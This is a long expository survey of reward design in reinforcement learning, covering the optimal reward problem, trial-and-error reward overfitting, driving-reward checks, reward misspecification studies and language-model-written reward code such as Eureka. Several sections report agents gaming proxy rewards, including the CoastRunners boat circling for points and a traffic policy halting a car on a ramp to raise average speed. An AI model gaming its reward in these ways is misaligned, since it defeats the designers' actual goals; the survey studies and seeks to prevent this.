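The optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based reward as long as the candidates include the fitness-based reward. Optimizing the reward also divides the work between two searches. In the hungry-thirsty task, the outer search selects a reward for relieving thirst, which is useful in every environment, and the agent learns within its life which corner has the water.

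The equation doesn't specify how to search, and training a learner for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which varies and selects small programs. Because this method wasn't limited to a fixed list of values, it found a better reward than the 2009 search did, using only hunger and thirst as inputs. Adding the agent's coordinates improved the reward slightly. Irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

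### Why a limited learner gains

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applied the same definition to engineering by separating the designer's reward, which measures success, from the agent's reward, which guides learning. His example is a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The agent can eat a worm or carry it to the fish as bait. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Fishing yields far more reward, but the agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn it.

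Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward favoured eating worms and penalised eating fish, which reverses the designer's values. An agent could learn to fish in that time, but it would have too few steps left to benefit. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured eating fish and penalised eating worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait on the way.

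For comparison, Sorg gave the agent the designer's own values, with the best constant added to all of them. That agent took up fishing only when its lifetime was at least about 40,000 steps, and with longer lifetimes it was still about 450 points behind. The best reward also depended on how often the agent acted at random. Random actions can make the agent eat its bait, so the more of them it took, the longer its lifetime had to be before fishing was worth encouraging.

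The general argument compares three agents. The usual agent is the best one the designer's computer can run with the designer's reward. The redesigned agent faces the same limits, but the designer may also choose its reward. The ideal agent has no limits of computation or design. Their scores on the designer's measure satisfy

$$\text{usual} \le \text{redesigned} \le \text{ideal}$$

The first inequality holds because the designer can always keep the original reward, and the second because no agent can outperform the ideal one. A new reward can therefore only recover performance lost because of the agent's limits. As those limits disappear, the usual agent approaches the ideal one, leaving nothing to recover.

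Sorg tested this with an agent that hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It can see the worm, and it plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Eight steps are always enough to foresee a meal. He let the search add a reward for actions that the agent had not taken recently in the same situation:

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. An action it took one step ago earns 0, and one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9. With no planning, the agent acted randomly whatever the reward. With one to seven steps of planning, the added reward helped, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. With eight or more steps, it no longer helped.

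In a harder version, the agent could plan ahead without limit but saw the worm only when standing on it. It also had no memory of which corridors it had just checked. With a reward for eating alone, it kept returning to places where it had once found food. Singh and colleagues report that it ate 1.1 worms on average over 10,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate about 60. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating, and the agent with this reward ate about 409 worms. In Sorg's longer runs of the same task, it ate about 65% as many worms per step as an agent that properly tracked where the worm could be.

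Potential-based shaping can't produce this result, because its influence fades with experience and this agent has to explore for its whole life.

A reward designed around an agent's weaknesses may also work in new environments, since the agent will still have those weaknesses there. Sorg built an agent whose model of the world failed in a dark room, where it couldn't tell two cells apart. The best reward penalized it for entering places it predicted badly. It then took the longer route around the room and collected about six times as much food. The same reward, with its numbers rounded, also worked well in a different grid, where a strong wind disrupted the agent's predictions. Two small grids are limited evidence, but they suggest that a designer can study the learner as well as the task when choosing a reward.

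### When the learner changes

An optimal reward is defined for a particular learner $A$, so the best reward for one learner may be poor for another. Booth, Knox and colleagues call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They measured it with 5,196 rewards in 200-step episodes of the hungry-thirsty task.

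They ranked the reward functions by how much time a Q-learner trained on each one spent not hungry, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, an agent trained on it was not hungry for about 94,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

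Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The correlations between the six pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Noise could have weakened these correlations, since each score averaged only ten runs. But the largest differences persisted when the team repeated those cases with up to 1,000 runs each.

Overfitting a reward to one algorithm can distort research as well as engineering. Suppose a team tunes a reward until its new algorithm works, then removes one component to test whether it matters. Performance may fall simply because the reward was tuned for the complete algorithm. A rival algorithm tested on the same reward would be at a similar disadvantage.

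### Thirty people choose four numbers

Designers seldom search through thousands of rewards. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 expert practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. To watch this process, the researchers recruited 30 people from four American research universities. They called the participants experts, though passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

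Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers of the reward. The researchers asked them to think aloud and to train at least three agents. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. The first 12 participants worked on the original six-by-six grid. Many struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

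Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Even so, 97% of participants added something to it. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with any of the three, an earlier reward beat the final choice by at least 20,000 not-hungry steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was correct in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One person abandoned a reward that gave about 28 not-hungry steps per episode with one standard algorithm and chose another that gave 0.2. However, the test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of the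 final choices may have been the best for the agents the participants were training.

For the other test, the researchers computed a nearly optimal policy for each final reward and checked whether it spent as much time not hungry as the best policy under the plain reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. So 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that misstated the task in at least one layout.

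One such reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent can collect 0.5 per step by staying at the water and drinking. If it walks to the food, it gains an extra 0.5 per step for as long as it can eat, which averages about ten steps if it arrives without thirst. But once thirst returns, it gets 0.55 less per step than it would by staying at the water, until it is back there.

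In the small grid, neighbouring corners are three moves apart and opposite corners are nine. By a rough calculation, a three-move trip has an expected gain of about 3.3 and a loss of about 1.6, so it is worth making. A nine-move trip has a gain of about 1.7 and a loss of about 3.7, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. The participant ranked the four conditions sensibly, but the reward still failed because the agent can repeat a fairly good condition indefinitely.

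Most participants reasoned this way. When the researchers coded what people said as they worked, 83% had weighed how good each condition was in itself. Only 30% had mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent would visit some conditions more often than others. The bicycle bonus had a related fault, because the agent could keep collecting it by riding in circles.

This test of correctness is stricter than Sorg's approach would require. It is based on what an almost unlimited planner would do with the reward, whereas Sorg showed that a limited learner may do best with a reward whose optimal policy is wrong. A "misstated" reward could therefore still train a useful agent within a fixed training budget. It becomes risky when someone improves the algorithm or trains for longer, because the agent may then find the policy that maximises the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining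 the reward twice, once to state the problem and compare algorithms, and once as a setting that researchers can tune freely to help the algorithm learn.

### Rewards set by selection

Evolution can also choose the rewards, with no person judging the candidates. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated organisms that inherited networks for evaluating their situation and learned from those evaluations during their lives. The only outside feedback was natural selection. An organism whose inherited evaluations taught it harmful habits would tend to leave fewer descendants. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two.

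In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that such an inner system of evaluation has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. Sorg's results support this, since the best reward changed whenever the learner's abilities did.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used selection on a much larger problem. Their agents played capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, seeing only the screen image and the game's points. Two teams try to take each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A reward given only for winning would be very sparse. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, but these points don't necessarily match how much each event helps the team win.

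Each agent therefore had its own rule $w$ for turning game points $\rho_t$ into reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy $\pi$ to increase the inner objective, and evolution adjusted $w$ to increase the outer one:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \Pr(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

This is the optimal reward problem with winning as the fitness function. Thirty agents trained together, playing with and against others of similar skill. From time to time, the system replaced a weak agent with a copy of a better one, changing the copy's reward rule and learning settings. The copy kept the original's skills, so unlike the 2009 search, this one didn't have to train a new learner from scratch for every candidate reward.

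Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. Agents with a hand-tuned reward improved but levelled off below strong human players. Agents trained with the full system played much better than strong humans, and a pair of them captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and won only 25% of their games. It is unclear how much of this performance came from the evolved rewards, because Jaderberg and colleagues also introduced population training and a new network design with memory.

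### Work since 2025

Recent papers have mostly kept the 2009 definition but changed the source of the candidate reward functions. *STRIDE* (2025), on walking humanoid robots, explicitly adapts the definition, but its candidates are pieces of code, whereas each candidate in Singh and colleagues' work was a set of four numbers. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) and *MLREF* (2026) pose the same problem and use language models to generate the candidates.

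*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead changes the reward as the learner progresses. In an example from one of its proofs, a new agent picks each action equally often. The designer first penalises only the worst action and rewards all the others equally, so the agent drops the worst one. The next reward also penalises the second worst. With four actions, the agent's chance of choosing the best one would rise from 1/4 to 1/3, then to 1/2 and finally to 1. Each reward describes the task poorly, but it corrects the current learner's next mistake.

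*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes searches that also vary what the agent observes and the situations it trains on. This fits Booth and colleagues' argument that fixing the reward before choosing the other parts of the learner could give worse results than optimising them together.

All of these methods need a fitness function that the designer trusts. In the hungry-thirsty task, the fitness function was time spent not hungry, which was correct by definition. The *Bird's-Eye View* gives the example of judging a trained robot hand by how reliably it picks up an object, regardless of how its reward combines distance, contact and height. *Leveraging LLMs* also allows the fitness function to be determined automatically. If that function is wrong, a better search makes the result worse, because it finds the reward that best trains the agent to exploit the error.

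## Hand-written rewards for driving

A racing game has a natural fitness function in the finishing order, but for road driving the designer must put collisions, journey time, comfort and traffic law on a single scale. People have mostly written the rewards for both by hand. Most of the published road-driving rewards that researchers have checked penalize crashes far too little.

### Two racing games

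*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the boat that circled to collect bonuses in the game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points only by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing its turns to reach them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally couldn't have earned as many points. A better learning algorithm would therefore not have given the agent a reason to return to the race.

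GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the driving simulator Gran Turismo, had a much longer reward. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe these terms:

| Term | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line of the track, with nothing gained while off course |
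| Leaving the track | Penalty that grows with speed and time off course |
| Walls | Penalty that grows with speed and time in contact |
| Tyre slip | Penalty for sliding |
| Passing | Bonus for gaining ground on a nearby opponent, and an equal loss for losing ground |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever is at fault |
| Hitting a car from behind | Penalty that grows with the difference in speed |
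| Unsporting collision | Extra fixed penalty, on one track only |

The progress term works like a potential function, so a car can't exploit it by circling as the boat did. The passing term works the same way, so the agent gains nothing by letting an opponent pass and then overtaking it again.

Fair play was harder to write down because human stewards decide who caused a collision, and their rules leave room for judgement. On the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the penalty for any collision made the agent timid. The team instead added the unsporting-collision penalty, which applied only when the agent had probably caused the contact, for example by hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight.

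Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the best human drivers on three tracks. In July 2021 the humans won by 86 points to 70. The team then enlarged the network, changed some inputs and rewards, and improved the mix of opponents used in training. GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reward. (Language models have since written rewards for the same game.)

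### Eight checks for a driving reward

On the road there is no finishing order to compare the reward with. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, therefore proposed eight checks that a designer can run on the reward itself, and applied them to 19 published papers. Each check looks for one problem:

- Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, without any guarantee that this is harmless.
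- Wrong preferences: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round.
- Wrong risk tolerance: the reward makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse.
- Loopholes: a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable because the reward encourages it.
- Missing attributes: the reward omits something that matters, such as the comfort of passengers.
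- Redundant attributes: the reward counts one outcome twice, as when it penalises both a collision and the repair bill.
- Trial and error: the designers adjusted the reward until their algorithm performed well.
- Incomplete description: the paper omits the discount factor, the length of a time step or something else that defines the task.

Knox and colleagues treat the first five as faults and the last three as warnings. They were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They examined ten rewards in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers had fully described its task. They judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one attribute from a list they had drawn up themselves, and they call this judgement highly subjective. All eight teams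 that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, as had most of the practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed.

The check for wrong preferences needs less judgement. It compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway along its route with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would rather leave the car parked. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 gives 1 for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the collision. Its return is about 501, while the parked car's is 0.

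Of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where road safety doesn't matter. Driving safely still scores higher than crashing, with a return of 1,003 under the CARLA reward. But for an agent that can't drive safely, a policy that crashes halfway through every trip scores higher than staying parked.

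### How many crashes a reward permits

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favor a dangerous policy. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives an example in which a safe arrival returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten and otherwise arrives safely has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it scores higher than staying parked, even though few people would ride in a car that crashes that often.

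The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same return. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a simple reward for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre path that takes 4 seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds.

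| Outcome | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays put for 20 seconds | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

A safe crossing scores 1.8 more than staying put, and a crash scores 9.1 less. About five safe crossings offset one crash, so the break-even probability of a safe crossing is $p \approx 0.835$. Five crossings of 20 metres plus half a crossing before the crash come to about 110 metres. Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying put for any car that travels more than about 110 metres per collision.

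The strictest of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a threshold of 1.02 kilometres per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, travel between collisions recorded by police. They then multiplied the risk by 37 to represent drunk driving. The LeTS-Drive threshold allows 2,000 times as many crashes as that estimate, so all nine rewards accept more crashes than a drunk teenager would have. The ratio implies roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision for drunk teenagers and about 75,000 for sober ones.

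These estimates depend on assumptions about path lengths and speeds, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used. But no plausible change in those assumptions would close a gap of 2,000.

The obvious fix is a larger crash penalty. To move the intersection reward's threshold to 2,000 kilometres, one crash would have to cancel out 100,000 safe crossings. That would take a penalty of about 180,000, compared with the 10 that Isele and colleagues used. A beginner that crashes often would then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or treating a small penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Some learning programs can still undo the correction because they clip every reward to a narrow range such as −1 to 1, which would make a collision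 penalty of a million no larger than the reward for arriving.

The other checks are harder to do by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can manually verify whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests starting from programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios. These programs could find situations where a reward encourages bad behaviour, but someone must still decide what the car should have done.

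### When a more capable agent does worse

A reward may also pass every test with one agent and fail with a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its network, its training time, the precision of its actions or the noise in its observations. They measured both the proxy and the true reward.

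In one traffic task, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers control most of them, and the trained policy controls the rest. The true reward depends on the average journey time, but the proxy uses the average speed, which can rise even when a car never completes its journey. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and the agent controls a tenth that is waiting to merge. If it merges, the others brake for it and all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp and never merges, the other nine continue at 25 metres per second, and the average speed is 22.5, counting the stopped car as zero.

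Policies with small networks merged the car into traffic. Above a certain network size, policies learned to stop the car on the ramp, so the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, and they found others when they varied the agent's abilities in other ways. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen both rewards improve with size, with no warning that the true reward would fall at the next size.

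Pan and colleagues chose proxy rewards that were wrong in instructive ways, so their experiments don't measure how often hacking happens with a carefully written reward. They also tried to detect the change in behavior automatically by comparing each new policy's actions with those of a trusted older policy. Their simple detectors worked well in some settings and poorly in others.

### A theorem about very capable agents

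Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of the same worry, an agent that finds the best possible policy for whatever reward it has. They conclude that the amount of information a designer must give such an agent to keep it from doing worse than one that knows nothing can be impractically large.

The model assumes that the reward depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by "consequentialist". An outcome is a whole future history, such as everything a program will observe while it runs a power grid. The model also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy $\hat r$ before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then maximises $\hat r$ with full knowledge of that environment. In the basic version, the true rewards $r^*$ of different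 outcomes are statistically independent of each other and of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against two baselines. An agent that acts without any information, like a robot with an untrained network, falls over and does little harm. An expert agent that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world in some way that nobody asked for. Call the average true reward in the arbitrary case $\bar V$ and its standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and the value of the best uninformed policy. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

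$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The second factor measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. It grows as good outcomes become rarer. In the first factor, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. This chance is tiny when outcomes are whole histories. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so identifying one good outcome isn't enough. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the designer needs to identify about a million good ones to expect that the agent can reach one of them.

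Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Under milder assumptions, the bound is much smaller. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a billion, the second factor is about 4 bits and the total is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. People could hardly supply that much by answering questions one at a time, but many existing datasets contain more. The claim that the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on good outcomes being far rarer than one in a thousand.

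The independence assumption is the most doubtful, because it means an agent that learns one collision is bad learns nothing about a collision one metre further on. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it in a second theorem, which puts outcomes into groups that each share a single reward. They argue that this grouping barely helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But they keep the groups independent of each other and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

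A third theorem shows that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy improves on the best uninformed policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough, provided that some of the best uninformed policies may be better than others. Even a little information helps the agent choose among policies that were already harmless. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early, but both also limit what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues see more promise in a reward that keeps changing as the agent and designer learn, which their theorems don't cover.

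### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a literal objective. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind, so it is good evidence about what the designer wants there and weak evidence about anything those environments don't contain.

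The method first assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work where they test them. If $w$ stands for the weights of the true reward and $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true return, under } w, \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns the written weights into a probability for each possible set of true weights. In a new environment, the agent plans cautiously, for example by choosing the route whose worst return under the plausible weights is highest.

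Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on paths and grass, and leaves ice out of the reward because the training area has none. A true weight of −10, 0 or +1 for ice would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is right. An agent that takes the reward literally treats ice as worth 0 and crosses it, while a cautious agent considers the −10 and takes a detour that lowers its reward by 3. The original experiments used a similar task in which the designer had not foreseen lava, and the agent avoided it because of its inferred uncertainty about the true reward.

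The robot would also make the same detour around harmless novelties, such as a new kind of paving. It can be uncertain about ice only if it has some way to represent ice as different from grass. The probabilities also take a lot of computation, since the method must work out what behaviour each alternative reward would have produced. The most serious limit is that the method assumes the reward worked in training. Given the CoastRunners score, inverse reward design would treat the boat's circling as evidence that OpenAI wanted it to circle.

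### Repairing a reward with comparisons

The repair method in Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, is meant for rewards that fail in training. It keeps the written reward and learns a correction $g$ from people's choices between pairs of runs:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction starts at zero. The designer trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. Someone says which run in each pair is better, a network learns a new correction from the answers, and the cycle repeats.

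More than one correction to the proxy can fit the same answers. In the merging example, suppose the proxy gives a run with a blocked ramp 22.5 and a run with a merge 20. Under the usual model of such choices, the probability that a person picks the merge is $1/(1+e^{2.5})$, or about 8%. If the person picks it, the network could raise the score of merging or lower the score of blocking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reason that hacking usually comes from a reward that is too high for something, so they add a penalty for changing the preferred run's score. The network then mainly lowers the rejected run's score. Taking 5 off the blocked run would raise the predicted probability to 92%. A further penalty discourages corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both penalties fade over time in case these guesses about the proxy are wrong.

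They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and a small gardening grid. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, so the original agent kept strict rules even when infections were low. In every task, the repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policies. In all but traffic control, the method at some stage did significantly better than each alternative, including methods that learn a reward from scratch. In traffic control, it matched the best alternative.

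All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. A person giving the answers instead would have to compare whole runs, which last 300 steps in traffic control and 5,760 in insulin dosing. Each curve averages only three training runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof requires noiseless answers of a particular kind and a comparison of every possible pair of runs. Further training can still expose errors in a repaired reward, and with the repaired insulin reward, performance eventually got worse.

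### From objectives to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure meant to avoid bad proxies from the start. The designer first lists everything they want from the task, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answers are ends in themselves. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways of saving time, so "minimise time" replaces them.

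The designer then finds measurable outcome variables for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds for time. These variables can fail to capture the objective. For "minimise collisions", Shi and Knox give the example of peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). A car that hits a cyclist may hardly slow down, so this measure could miss one of the worst collisions. They recommend using several measures when one is easy to exploit, but this depends on someone noticing that it is exploitable.

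Next, the designer draws a graph of which variables cause which others and assigns each a measurement cost. A variable needs no term if the reward already covers all its direct causes. Suppose fuel and tolls together determine the total expense of a trip. If fuel and tolls each have a measurement cost of 1 and the total has a measurement cost of 3, the reward should include fuel and tolls but not the total. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the adequate set with the lowest total measurement cost.

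This works only if the graph is correct. If the designer leaves a parking fee out of the graph, the reward will omit it too. Moving from effects to causes also tends to conflict with the first of Knox and colleagues' checks. The further back a designer goes, the more likely the variable is to describe how the car drives, such as its speed or lane position, and much of the shaping in the published rewards began with variables like these.

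The last step is to set the weights by asking someone questions about hypothetical trips. Suppose the reward has two terms, time and money. If the person would rather save 10 minutes than $4, but would rather save $8 than 10 minutes, a minute is worth between 40 and 80 cents to them. Each answer narrows the range, and the next question tests the middle of what is left. With $n$ terms, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to $n$ times the logarithm of the precision required.

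This assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that the person answers consistently. One mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right weights. Questions about collisions are especially difficult. To place the threshold at 75,000 kilometres per collision, a person would have to say how many minutes saved over thousands of trips would justify one crash.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a closely related method on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. It also learns weights from choices between imagined runs, and the two runs in each pair differ in at most two features to make the choice easier. They report that it needed no more answers than a method that compared real runs. However, the answers came from a known reward function or a language model,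 so they too did not test whether people can answer such questions reliably.

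## Reward code written by language models

Most reward functions are short programs, so a language model that can write software can also draft them. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate the trial and error that experts usually use to design rewards. The model writes several drafts, a computer trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. The method works well on many simulated robots, but it needs a way to tell a good agent from a bad one.

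### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later systems follow:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
4. A fitness function, which the user supplies, scores each trained policy. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
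5. GPT-4 receives that reward again, together with the values of its terms and of the fitness score at several points in training, and writes 16 new versions.

A search runs for five rounds and so tests up to 80 rewards. This is the optimal reward problem from the hungry-thirsty task, with a language model proposing the candidate rewards.

Writing many drafts at once protects against coding errors. If half of all drafts crashed, the chance that every draft in a batch of 16 would crash is about 1 in 65,000. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 drafts ran.

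The training statistics in step 5 help the model decide what to change. A low fitness score shows that the robot failed, but not which part of the reward was at fault. If one term stays flat throughout training, the agent isn't learning anything from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. On nine of the tasks, leaving out the values of the separate terms lowered the average score by 28.6%.

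One reward that Eureka wrote is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand earned more by moving away. A revision replaced this with $e^{-10d}$, where $d$ is the distance, which is 1 at contact and falls to 0.37 at $d = 0.1$. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object at a speed $\omega$ above 0.5:

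$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

This term mistakenly penalizes spinning much too fast less than spinning slightly too fast. The penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A search that ranks rewards by how well the trained policy scores can keep a mistake like this if the other terms make up for it.

### The comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They reported that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results show that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other).

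The researchers who designed the benchmark tasks wrote the human rewards that came with them. Other people had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with these rewards, which gave the human rewards an advantage. Eureka had an advantage too, because it could check every draft against the same fitness function used to compare its rewards with the human ones.

Eureka got better results from two rounds of 16 drafts than from 32 first attempts, so revision mattered as well as the number of drafts. When it started from human-written rewards, it improved on them, even if they were poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

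Text2Reward, which Xie and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses a language model to write reward code from an instruction and a short hand-written summary of the environment. It does not use a fitness function. In the interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained agent and types what should change.

### Eight rewards for pressing a button

By 2026 there were many variants of this loop, each tested with its own tasks, language model and learning algorithm. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic therefore built a common framework, BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, describes it.

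In one round of a Eureka run, the task was for a robot arm to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. The system then trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best reward produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, while the worst produced one that never did. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how the values of that reward's terms, such as those for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training. The model used this record to write a revised version.

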